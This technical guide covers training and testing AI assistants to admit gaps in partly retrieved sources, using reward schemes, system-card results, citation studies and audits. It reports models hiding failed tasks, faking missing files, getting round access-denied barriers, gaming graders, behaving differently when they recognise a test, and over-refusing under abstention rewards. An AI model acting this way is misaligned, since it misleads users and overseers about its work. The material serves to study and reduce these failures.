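> It closes on 30 June, according to the newspaper's opening paragraphs. [newspaper] Another outlet, citing the same report, puts job losses at about 400. [other outlet] I couldn't read the rest of the newspaper's article and didn't find the reason for the closure.

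## Training models to report gaps instead of filling them

Instructions to admit a failure work much better with some models than with others. A company that builds its own model, or a developer who starts from an open one, can instead train the model to admit failures. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model learns either to report a missing reason or to invent one, depending on which scores higher.

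### Why guessing pays

If the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. For example, a model with a 10% chance of guessing why the factory is closing averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

Now suppose the grader also subtracts *k* points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, a guess earns on average:

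```
p − (1 − p) × k  =  p × (1 + k) − k
```

If a correct answer gains 1 point, an error loses *k* points and abstaining scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right has a positive expected score only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The model should therefore guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when *k* = 1, and more than 75% likely when *k* = 3. A guess with a 60% chance gains 0.2 points on average under the first penalty and loses 0.6 under the second. Giving *r* points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, also sets a threshold, because guessing then has the higher expected score only when *p* is greater than *r*.

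Neither scheme's score depends on where an answer came from. Suppose the model recalls the company's losses, is 95% sure that they explain the closure, and attributes that explanation to the newspaper. Even with *k* = 3, it earns the full point whenever the guess is right and averages 0.8 points. The better the model's memory, the less this penalty discourages it from presenting recalled content as retrieved.

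The reward therefore needs a separate term for where a claim came from. The grader could subtract *m* points whenever the model credits a source with something that the received text does not contain, even if the statement is true. Since a guess can earn at most 1 point, *m* = 1 is enough to remove any gain from false attribution. If the grader catches only half of these cases, *m* has to be 2. However, if the grader sometimes rejects sound citations, a high penalty will teach the model to avoid citing.

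### Practising with broken tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an early large-scale attempt to reward a model for admitting that it could not finish a task. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access. Others required a web browser or another tool that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. OpenAI also removed important content from users' requests, such as an image that the question was about.

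The table shows the share of answers that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's actions or reasoning. The earlier model is o3.

| Test | GPT-5 (thinking version) | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Coding | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Questions about a missing image | 0.09 | 0.87 |

These differences are large, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain all of them. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a public set of vague, badly formed or unanswerable questions that a model should decline, GPT-5 scored only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for o3. A disabled browser or an error code is a clear sign of failure. When retrieval returns two readable paragraphs of a news report, the task is more like AbstentionBench, because the model has to detect that the answer is missing without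 such a sign.

OpenAI still runs a test of this kind. In the version described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The ratio doesn't show how often Astra fails, and OpenAI calls the test "very simple". *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI, also includes a broken-search test.

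The Astra card also includes a test relevant to paywalls. OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces where they ran into barriers such as access-denied errors. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had ended, so it is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new situations. Looking for another way in is also a different response to a gap from reporting it or inventing an answer.

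Progress may not have been steady. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report by the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen does not identify the comparison model, and the coding result may not apply to search.

Anthropic uses similar tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview avoided making things up on 84.8% of prompts that called for a tool it did not have, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out an invented tool call and an invented result, as if a database had replied. Mythos Preview scored higher, 93.8%, when the prompt referred to a missing attachment. These figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's because each company wrote its own prompts and its own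 definition of failure.

### Rewarding right answers leaves citations unchanged

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to find correct answers also teaches it to cite its sources properly. They studied Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents whose developers rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. All three started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, so any difference from that model comes from the later training.

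The researchers used the planting test, which copies words from the answer into another passage and checks whether the citation moves there. They then subtracted the control rate, which is how often the models cited that passage without the planted words. The control rate is zero in the main test. They had to measure it in a variant that swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, where the models cited the unplanted passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The table gives the percentage of citations that moved in the main test.

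| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did reliably better than the base model. R-Search did worse on all four sets, but only the three-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically reliable, and not under looser scoring.

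The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points. A fall of that size would have halved the base model's rate on NQ. The result therefore makes a large improvement unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a change of two or three points.

Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair, but the agents had learned to search repeatedly and in a different format. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The agents might also cite differently when they choose their own evidence. The experiment did not include a version of the model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of the data.

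This is probably because these rewards compare the final answer with a reference answer and ignore the citation, so an agent is not penalized for citing the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan propose running the planting test during training and subtracting points when the citation follows the planted words. This doesn't require a judge model, since software can check the citation number.

The penalty would need to be combined with other terms, because a model that always cited the first passage would never follow the planted words and so would never lose points. The researchers also always put the planted words at the end of a passage, so a model could learn to ignore endings. Because the planted words are in the passage, the penalty might also penalize a model for obeying an instruction to answer from the text.

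### Rewarding the citation itself

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built a reward from the same idea as ContextCite, which estimates a passage's influence by removing it. SelfCite scores a citation by asking two questions about the statement it follows:

- **Necessity.** How much less likely is the model to write the statement if the cited sentences are removed?
- **Sufficiency.** How likely is the model to write it if the cited sentences are all it has?

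If *C* is the whole context and *E* the cited part, the two scores are:

```
necessity    =  log p(statement | C)  −  log p(statement | C without E)
sufficiency  =  log p(statement | E)  −  log p(statement | C)
reward       =  log p(statement | E)  −  log p(statement | C without E)
```

The reward is the sum of the two scores, and the term for the whole context cancels out. In the invented example used earlier to explain ContextCite, the model writes "The factory will close on 30 June" with probability 0.90 when it has all three passages. The table compares two possible citations for that sentence.

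| Citation | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date paragraph | 0.03 | 0.80 | 3.4 | −0.1 | 3.3 |
| Headline | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.1 | −3.8 | −3.7 |

Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that could already write citations. For each statement, they had it propose ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on about 2,000 document-and-question pairs to prefer the improved citations to its original ones. On a standard long-document test, the combined score for precision and recall rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten. The answers were about as accurate as before.

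The training worked only because the researchers kept the model from learning to cite more text instead of better text. This was a risk because the highest-reward citations tended to be slightly longer than the original ones. To prevent it, they added random nearby sentences to the original citations until the two were equally long. Without this step, the average citation on the full test grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and the combined score on one set of questions fell from 64.1 to 60.5. With it, the score rose to 71.5. Training on too many examples also made citations longer. With 8,000 examples, the average citation reached 195 tokens and most of the gain disappeared.

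SelfCite rewards citing text that influenced the answer, but in the test GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement. The results therefore show that citations supported the statements better, but not how much more faithful they became.

The reward has a more serious flaw when pages are only partly retrieved. Suppose the probability that the model writes that the company made losses stays between 0.19 and 0.20 whichever passages it has. Citing the newspaper then earns a reward of roughly zero, and so does citing nothing, so training barely favors the honest choice of leaving the sentence uncited. A developer could require a minimum reward before attaching any citation, which would leave the recalled sentence uncited. SelfCite also changes only the citations, so it cannot teach a model to drop the sentence or to mention what is missing.

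### Rewarding abstention

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that covers the decision whether to answer. It trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable amount for replying that it has too little information.

Their simplest version gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining. By the arithmetic above, a model should then gain from abstaining only on questions it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. But a model without earlier search training ended up refusing 99.9% of questions and answering none correctly, compared with 49% answered correctly when abstaining earned nothing.

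Part of the reason is probably how the training compares attempts. The method, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question, and normally divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. If seven attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets a relative score of about 2.6 whether its reward was 0.05 or 0.95, the same score a lone correct answer would get. On hard questions, even a tiny reward for abstaining can therefore reinforce it as strongly as a correct answer, and abstaining is much easier than searching.

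A model that had first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model did not collapse in this way. But a flat reward still cost it many correct answers, so Zhang and colleagues made the reward depend on the question:

```
reward for abstaining  =  1 − p^γ
```

Here *p* is how often an earlier version of the model answered that question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. The exponent *γ*, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage the model to try. With *γ* = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.37 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. Answering becomes the better choice once the chance of success passes about 25%. The software also lowers the reward when the model abstains more than expected across a batch of questions and raises it when the model abstains less.

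| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Flat, 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Flat, 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| By question, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

All four rows start from the model with the example searches. The question-by-question reward prevents about as many wrong answers as the flat reward of 0.20 and keeps four more correct answers in every hundred.

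This method is useful for an assistant that must either answer or decline, but it covers only whole answers. It also rewards the model for accurately estimating its chances of being right, whatever the source of the answer. If the model learned the factory owner's name in training, *p* is high and abstaining earns little, even when the search returned nothing about the owner. For the factory question, the reward should depend on whether the fragment contains the answer to each part. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their method may teach a model to refuse more often on topics it has learned less about, including minority cultures and less widely used languages.

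*KbSD* (2026) teaches the model from demonstrations rather than from a score alone. A teacher copy of the model receives hints about the model's existing knowledge, the stability of its answers and the reliability of the retrieved text. It then writes out reasoning suited to each question. In some cases it examines the evidence and declines to answer, and in others it reconciles memory with the search results. The student copy learns to produce the same reasoning without the hints. This is closer to what a partial answer needs, because the model can learn to identify which part came from memory.

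### Building training data from cut documents

A developer can create examples of partial retrieval by cutting complete articles at known points. Suppose the full factory report gives the closing date in its second paragraph, the job losses in its fourth and the reason in its fifth. The developer can cut it after the second paragraph, cut it after the fourth, or leave it whole, which gives three versions of the same question, each with a different correct response. Because the developer has the full text, they know which parts of the question each version covers.

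1. **Choose articles the model cannot already know.** Recent news works well, as do older articles with invented names and figures. Otherwise the model could answer the missing parts from memory.
2. **Record the answering words.** For each part of the question, mark every sentence that answers it, including conditions such as "unless the company finds a buyer".
3. **Cut on both sides of an answer.** One version should stop just before the answering sentence and another just after it. The model then has to read the text rather than judge by its length.
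4. **Check for leaks.** The answer may survive in the headline, a caption, the page's metadata or another search result.
5. **Vary the signs of a cut.** Some examples should have a `PARTIAL` record, some only a subscription notice and some no sign at all. Complete short articles belong in the mix too, so that the model does not learn to call every short text a fragment.

Chandradevan and colleagues built a test collection by deleting passages from an index, and their work shows how strict the leak check has to be. They kept a question only if its answer was easy to find in the full index and absent from the 50 best passages remaining after the deletion. This left 257 of the 2,837 questions in one set. A further filter removed any other passage that contained the answer, and a scan of the 266,969 passages shown to the models found no leaks. The tool still returned the usual number of passages,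 so the length of the list could not reveal the deletion.

They also excluded yes-or-no answers, bare numbers and years, which are hard to check for leaks. Training data for news questions must include them, because readers ask about closing dates and job figures. Using invented figures that appear nowhere else would avoid the problem.

The grader can then score each part separately:

| What the model does | Fragment answers the part | Fragment does not answer it |
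|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer and cites the fragment | 1 if the fragment supports it | −*m*, even if the answer is true |
| Says that the text received does not answer it | 0 | *r* |

Let *q* be the model's estimate of the probability that the fragment answers the part. If the model reads the answer correctly whenever the fragment contains it, answering has a higher expected reward than reporting a gap when *q* is greater than (*r* + *m*)/(1 + *r* + *m*). With *r* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 60% sure that the answer is in the text. This reward requires the model to judge whether the fragment contains the answer, whereas the ordinary reward requires it to judge whether the answer is true.

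A true statement that the model labels as recalled needs a third row, perhaps with a score of 0, so that the model isn't penalized for offering useful background or rewarded for adding it everywhere.

### How this training can go wrong

The proportion of unanswerable examples in the training data doesn't reliably control how often a model abstains. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, the model without earlier search training refused 52.2% of test questions, while the one with it refused 1.8%. Scoring each part of an answer separately may reduce over-refusal, because a model that declines everything loses the points for the parts it could have answered. The developer should still track refusals on parts the sources cover, and stop training if they rise.

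If the grader rewards any mention of missing text, the model can end every answer with "some information may be unavailable" and earn points whenever the document is cut. The grader should give points only when the model names the part it could not answer, and subtract points when the model reports a gap in a complete article. Otherwise, training will produce over-hedged answers.

**Exploiting the grader.** Training favours whatever the judge model accepts, even when the judge is wrong. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to "'trick' fallible graders". SelfCite showed a related problem when the model was trained without the length correction. The highest-reward citations were accurate and only slightly longer, but the model learned to write much longer and less accurate ones. A model trained on honest-sounding explanations could similarly learn phrases that the judge rewards,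 such as "I was only able to read the opening", and use them when it had read the whole article.

Truncated documents offer some protection, because the point where each text ends is recorded and software can check the model's account against it without a judge. Software can confirm that a quotation appears before the cut, or that "the first two paragraphs" accurately describes what the model received. Paraphrases still need a judge, and using one from another company for the final tests makes it harder for the model to pass by tailoring its answers to the judge used in training.

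A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. The GPT-6 Astra card tracks what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model considers in its written reasoning how someone will grade or monitor it. An ordinary news page that stops after two paragraphs is much harder to recognise as a test than an obviously disabled search tool, which is another reason to train on realistically truncated sources and to keep some kinds of failure out of training altogether.

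## Testing an assistant on partly retrieved sources

A developer who has instructed or trained an assistant to report gaps still has to check whether it does. The usual tests of cited answers measure whether each citation supports the statement beside it, which is slightly different from whether the assistant reports gaps.

### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they follow. Researchers differ on details such as how to count partial support. To measure recall, Hirsch and colleagues first use a judge model to classify whether each sentence needs a citation, so that transitional remarks don't lower the score.

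Suppose the assistant writes this about the factory:

> The factory will close on 30 June. [newspaper] About 400 jobs will go. [other outlet] The company made losses last year. [newspaper] Those losses are the reason for the closure.

All four sentences need a source. If the judge reads only the text the assistant received, the cited sources support the first two, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations are good, so precision is 67%.

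If the assistant deletes the last two sentences, both scores rise to 100%, but the user still doesn't know that the newspaper's text stopped after two paragraphs or that the reason is missing. Adding "I didn't find the reason" leaves both scores at 100% because that sentence needs no citation, so the scores don't distinguish an answer that admits the reason is missing from one that doesn't mention it.

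The scores also depend on which text the judge reads. A judge given the full article may approve statements based on paragraphs the assistant never received. Giving the judge only the fragment prevents this, but the judge may then approve "The report gives no reason for the closure" when the missing text does give one. A test of partial retrieval needs both texts and a record of where the article was cut off.

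### Downloading the cited pages again

Outside testers usually have no record of what reached the model, so they download the cited pages themselves. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way. Each model searched the web and wrote a research report. Software then paired sentences with their citations, fetched the cited pages and scored whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

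For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Among the 11 leading commercial models, 81–96% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39–77% supported the facts. Support also fell as the researchers let two of the models make more tool calls:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
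| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes models worse at combining facts. That may be right, but the scoring method could also account for some of the decline.

One cause is that the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. The software would fail two of the three sentences in the earlier factory paragraph, which has a single citation at the end. That penalty is fair, but an invented fact gets the same score as a true one that lacks its own citation.

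The software also scores each sentence-citation pair separately, so it fails sentences whose support is split between two pages. Reports based on more searches may contain more of these sentences.

The relevance judge receives only the first 5,000 characters of a page, and the fact judge may have the same limit. The paper gives no limit for the fact judge, and its outline of the procedure passes the fetched page to both. If the limit does apply, the fact judge would fail correct statements taken from further down the page, because it gives no credit for facts it cannot find. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens, or roughly 10,000 characters, so the limit would hide about half of a typical page.

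Paywalls add to the uncertainty. A paywalled page counts as a broken link if it refuses access, but as a working link if it returns a success code with only the first two paragraphs. In the second case, any fact from later paragraphs looks unsupported, even if the assistant had licensed access to the whole article.

The size of the test is also unclear. The paper describes 130 research questions, but some models' reported success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are possible with 30 questions and not with 130. The 39–77% range is best read as how often a freshly downloaded page supported the sentences the software had linked to it. The share of false statements could be much lower than the share of unsupported ones.

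A simpler failure is citing a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Between 5% and 18% did not open. They classed an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. By this definition, 3.0% of the addresses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were invented, compared with 13.3% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent.

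Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate them, because a real page that nobody archived counts as invented. The ten systems are also several generations old. In a further experiment, three newer models could check their own links while answering, which reduced dead links from 5–16% to under 1%. The checker could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, partly because of paywalls and blocked bots.

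A developer with access to the fetch log can use a simpler check. Hirsch and colleagues discard any cited address that is not among the pages the system retrieved. This catches invented addresses and real pages that the assistant never opened, and paywalls do not affect it.

### Audits of public assistants

The broadcasters' toolkit of common mistakes came out of a larger audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had produced in May and June 2025, without knowing which assistant had written each one.

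The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. These included citations that did not support the statement, answers with no sources and false claims about sources. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been 18%.

Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants, but they lifted the blocks for the test. The results therefore describe assistants with unusually good access to the requested sources. They don't show how often an assistant hides the fact that a site blocked it, and sourcing problems could be more common when access fails.

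After the study, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures, which suggests that no repeat study had been published by then.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve. Xu and colleagues add the two figures to report that 11.0% of claims were unsupported, but the second figure is less certain because some of those claims may have come from parts of pages that Google had and the researchers did not.

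*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. Four answered more than 90% correctly. Over 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong page or no relevant page, and when a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always extracted the right answer. Testing failed retrieval is therefore more urgent than testing reading comprehension. But BBC stories are easy to find and open, and none of these three audits controlled how much of a page the assistant received.

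### Breaking the retrieval on purpose

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) controlled what models could access. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that could not be completed as asked because a tool was broken or a file was missing or unhelpful. A judge model then checked whether each final reply disclosed the problem or the real source of the answer.

| Problem | Average share of replies that did not disclose it |
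|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was disabled | 62.5% |
| The file opened but did not settle the question | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, and the model used a similar one | 53.6% |
| There was no tool to download the file | 72.0% |
| The file did not exist online | 60.7% |

In the last kind of task, the models also wrote a fake version of the missing file in 45.0% of cases, without any hint that it was fake. The researchers call this behavior "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their managers. Their definition requires only that the final reply imply more success than the log shows, so the results are not evidence of intent to deceive.

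The second row comes closest to a partly retrieved page, because the tool worked but the text was inadequate. Ten of the 11 models disclosed this problem less often than they disclosed a disabled tool. That fits the general pattern that models are worse at reporting failures that come without an error message. However, Guo and colleagues describe these files as incomplete, ambiguous or irrelevant and give one rate for all of them, so there is no separate rate for texts that were cut short.

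Many of the tasks also required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers removed that requirement for three models, the share of replies that hid the problem fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. *Failure-Transparent Agents* likewise reports a high rate of false success on fixed-choice requests. A tester should therefore let the assistant write freely in the main test and test strict formats separately. Otherwise, a low disclosure rate may only mean that the format prevented disclosure.

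Telling models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the same three models still did not disclose 25–50% of the failures. A developer should test an honesty instruction in the finished product before relying on it.

In a system with several models, the one that writes the answer may receive no sign that retrieval failed. Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to trace a faulty sentence in the final report back to the step that introduced the fault. They check whether the model that wrote the sentence had support for it in its input. If it did, they repeat the check on the model that supplied that input, and continue back until they find a model that lacked support for what it wrote.

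In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the model that assembles the report. The orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the model that writes research notes, but many faulty notes never reach the report. Counting each model's mistakes would therefore have led the developers to focus on the wrong model. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes rather than unsupported statements. In TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on a smaller model, 95% of final errors were unsupported statements.

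The same approach works for a lost `PARTIAL` status. If the model that fetched the newspaper received the status but left it out of its notes, the writer could not have reported it. The developer should then add a status field to the notes, since a stricter prompt for the writer would not help.

### A test with cut documents

Cut articles like those described for training also work as a test, because the tester knows exactly what the assistant received and what it missed. The test has five steps:

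1. **Choose complete articles and write two questions for each.** The article should answer one near the beginning and the other near the end. None of the articles should have appeared in training.
2. **Make two versions.** One is intact. The other stops between the two answers.
3. **Serve them through the assistant's normal fetch tool.** The tool should read from saved copies, with live search turned off, and log every word that reaches the model. Testing the cut version with and without a `PARTIAL` record will show how much the assistant depends on it.
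4. **Ask each question about each version in a new conversation.** Otherwise, the assistant could remember the intact article when it receives the cut one.
5. **Score the answer and its stated origin separately.** One score records whether the answer is right, wrong or absent. The other records whether the assistant credits the article, another source, its own memory or nothing, and whether the log agrees.

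The correct behaviour differs in only one of the four cases:

| Version | Question answered early | Question answered late |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Answer and cite the article | Report that the text received does not answer it |
| Intact | Answer and cite the article | Answer and cite the article |

The intact versions are controls. If the assistant can't answer the late question even with the whole article, its silence about the cut version may come from poor reading. The controls also catch an assistant that adds a warning about missing text to every answer.

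A tester who can't replace a public assistant's fetch tool can publish invented articles on a website, clearly marked as test material, and set the server to send only the opening of each one. Chen, Canini and colleagues used their own web pages in a similar way. The server's log records what it sent, but the assistant's software may pass less than that to the model.

### A worked result

Suppose a developer runs this test on two systems with 200 articles. Two questions about two versions of each article give 800 answers per system. These numbers are invented:

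| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut article, early question (200)** | | |
| Right answer | 190 | 186 |
| **Cut article, late question (200)** | | |
| Right answer | 80 | 12 |
| Wrong answer | 90 | 8 |
| No answer | 30 | 180 |
| Reports that the text received does not answer it | 30 | 186 |
| Credits the article with an answer it did not receive | 150 | 6 |
| **Intact article (400)** | | |
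| Right answer, early question | 192 | 190 |
| Right answer, late question | 188 | 182 |
| Wrongly reports missing text | 2 | 10 |

System A gives 650 right answers out of 800, an accuracy of 81%. System B gives 570, or 71%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose A.

Most of A's overall lead of ten percentage points comes from the late questions about cut articles, where A gets 80 right and B gets 12. A could not have read those 80 answers, so it must have recalled or guessed them, and it gets another 90 wrong. It reports that text is missing on only 15% of these questions, compared with 93% for B. It also cites the article as the source of 150 answers that were not in the text it received.

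Citation scores could make A look even better if the judge reads the complete articles, because it will find support there for A's right answers and approve their citations. Those citations fail if the judge reads only the logged text.

However, B wrongly reports missing text in 10 of 400 answers about intact articles, and it gets slightly fewer of the answerable questions right. Whether that is acceptable depends on the product, so the developer should report accuracy, disclosure, false credit and false warnings separately. In a single average, A's lucky guesses would offset its false claims about what it had read.

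### Checking the judge

As in training, software can do part of the scoring by comparing the answer with the log, but a judge model still has to decide, for example, whether a vague remark counts as disclosure.

The judge's mistakes can change the results considerably. Let *t* be the true disclosure rate, *s* the share of real disclosures that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as disclosures. The measured rate is:

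```
measured  =  s × t  +  f × (1 − t)
```

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, System A's true rate of 15% would appear as 22%, and System B's 93% as 84%. The gap between them would shrink from 78 points to 62. A developer who knows *s* and *f* can reverse the calculation:

```
t  =  (measured − f) / (s − f)
```

To estimate them, people should label a random sample of answers from each system without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each system needs its own sample because the judge may interpret one system's style more generously. In Mohammadi's pilot, changing the judge erased the difference between two models, which is a good reason to use a second judge from another company. Guo and colleagues used only GPT-5 as a judge, and it was also one of the 11 models they tested.

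The sample of human labels also has to be large enough. For example, Hirsch and colleagues compared their method with human judgments on only 50 sentences, so their agreement rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### Answers the model already has

Chatbots can guess the right answers to questions about recent news even without sources. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, the chatbots still answered 51–61% of the questions correctly, compared with 89–97% with search. Random guessing would have given 20%, since each question had five options. The models' training had ended before the events, so they were probably using background knowledge and clues in the options.

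The cut-document test should therefore ask open questions, and the tester should first ask each one several times without the article. The tester should keep the questions a system can answer unaided in a separate group, because they test whether the assistant presents recalled content as something it read. The other questions test whether it invents an answer when it has nothing to recall. Replacing names and figures, as in the value-swapping experiments described earlier, can turn a familiar article into an unfamiliar one. The tester has to repeat this screening for each system, because models differ in what they can recall.

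### How many articles to use

For a rate *p* measured on *n* separate articles, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

```
1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

System A's disclosure rate of 15% on 200 articles has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 40 articles and a rate near 50%, the margin would be about 15 points. Guo and colleagues' rates are consistent with 40 tasks of each kind, so small differences between their models could be due to chance. GPT-5 hid none of the failures when the requested file did not exist, but if there were 40 such tasks, its true rate of hiding them could still be as high as 7%.

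Running the same question repeatedly adds less information than using new articles. If *m* runs on each article have a correlation of *r*, the results are worth about this many independent articles:

```
n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

Five runs on each of 200 articles produce 1,000 answers. If runs on the same article usually agree (*r* = 0.8), those answers give only about as much information as one run on each of 238 articles.

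Sample size matters most when a developer is comparing two prompts. Hirsch and colleagues measured a gain of about five points in citation recall from using raw snippets, but they tested only 50 questions. The standard errors before and after the change were about 4 points, so the gain could be chance unless it was consistent from question to question. The invented Systems A and B differ so much in disclosure that 200 articles are enough. Reliably detecting an improvement from 90% to 93% would take about 1,350 articles for each prompt, or fewer if both prompts are tested on the same articles.
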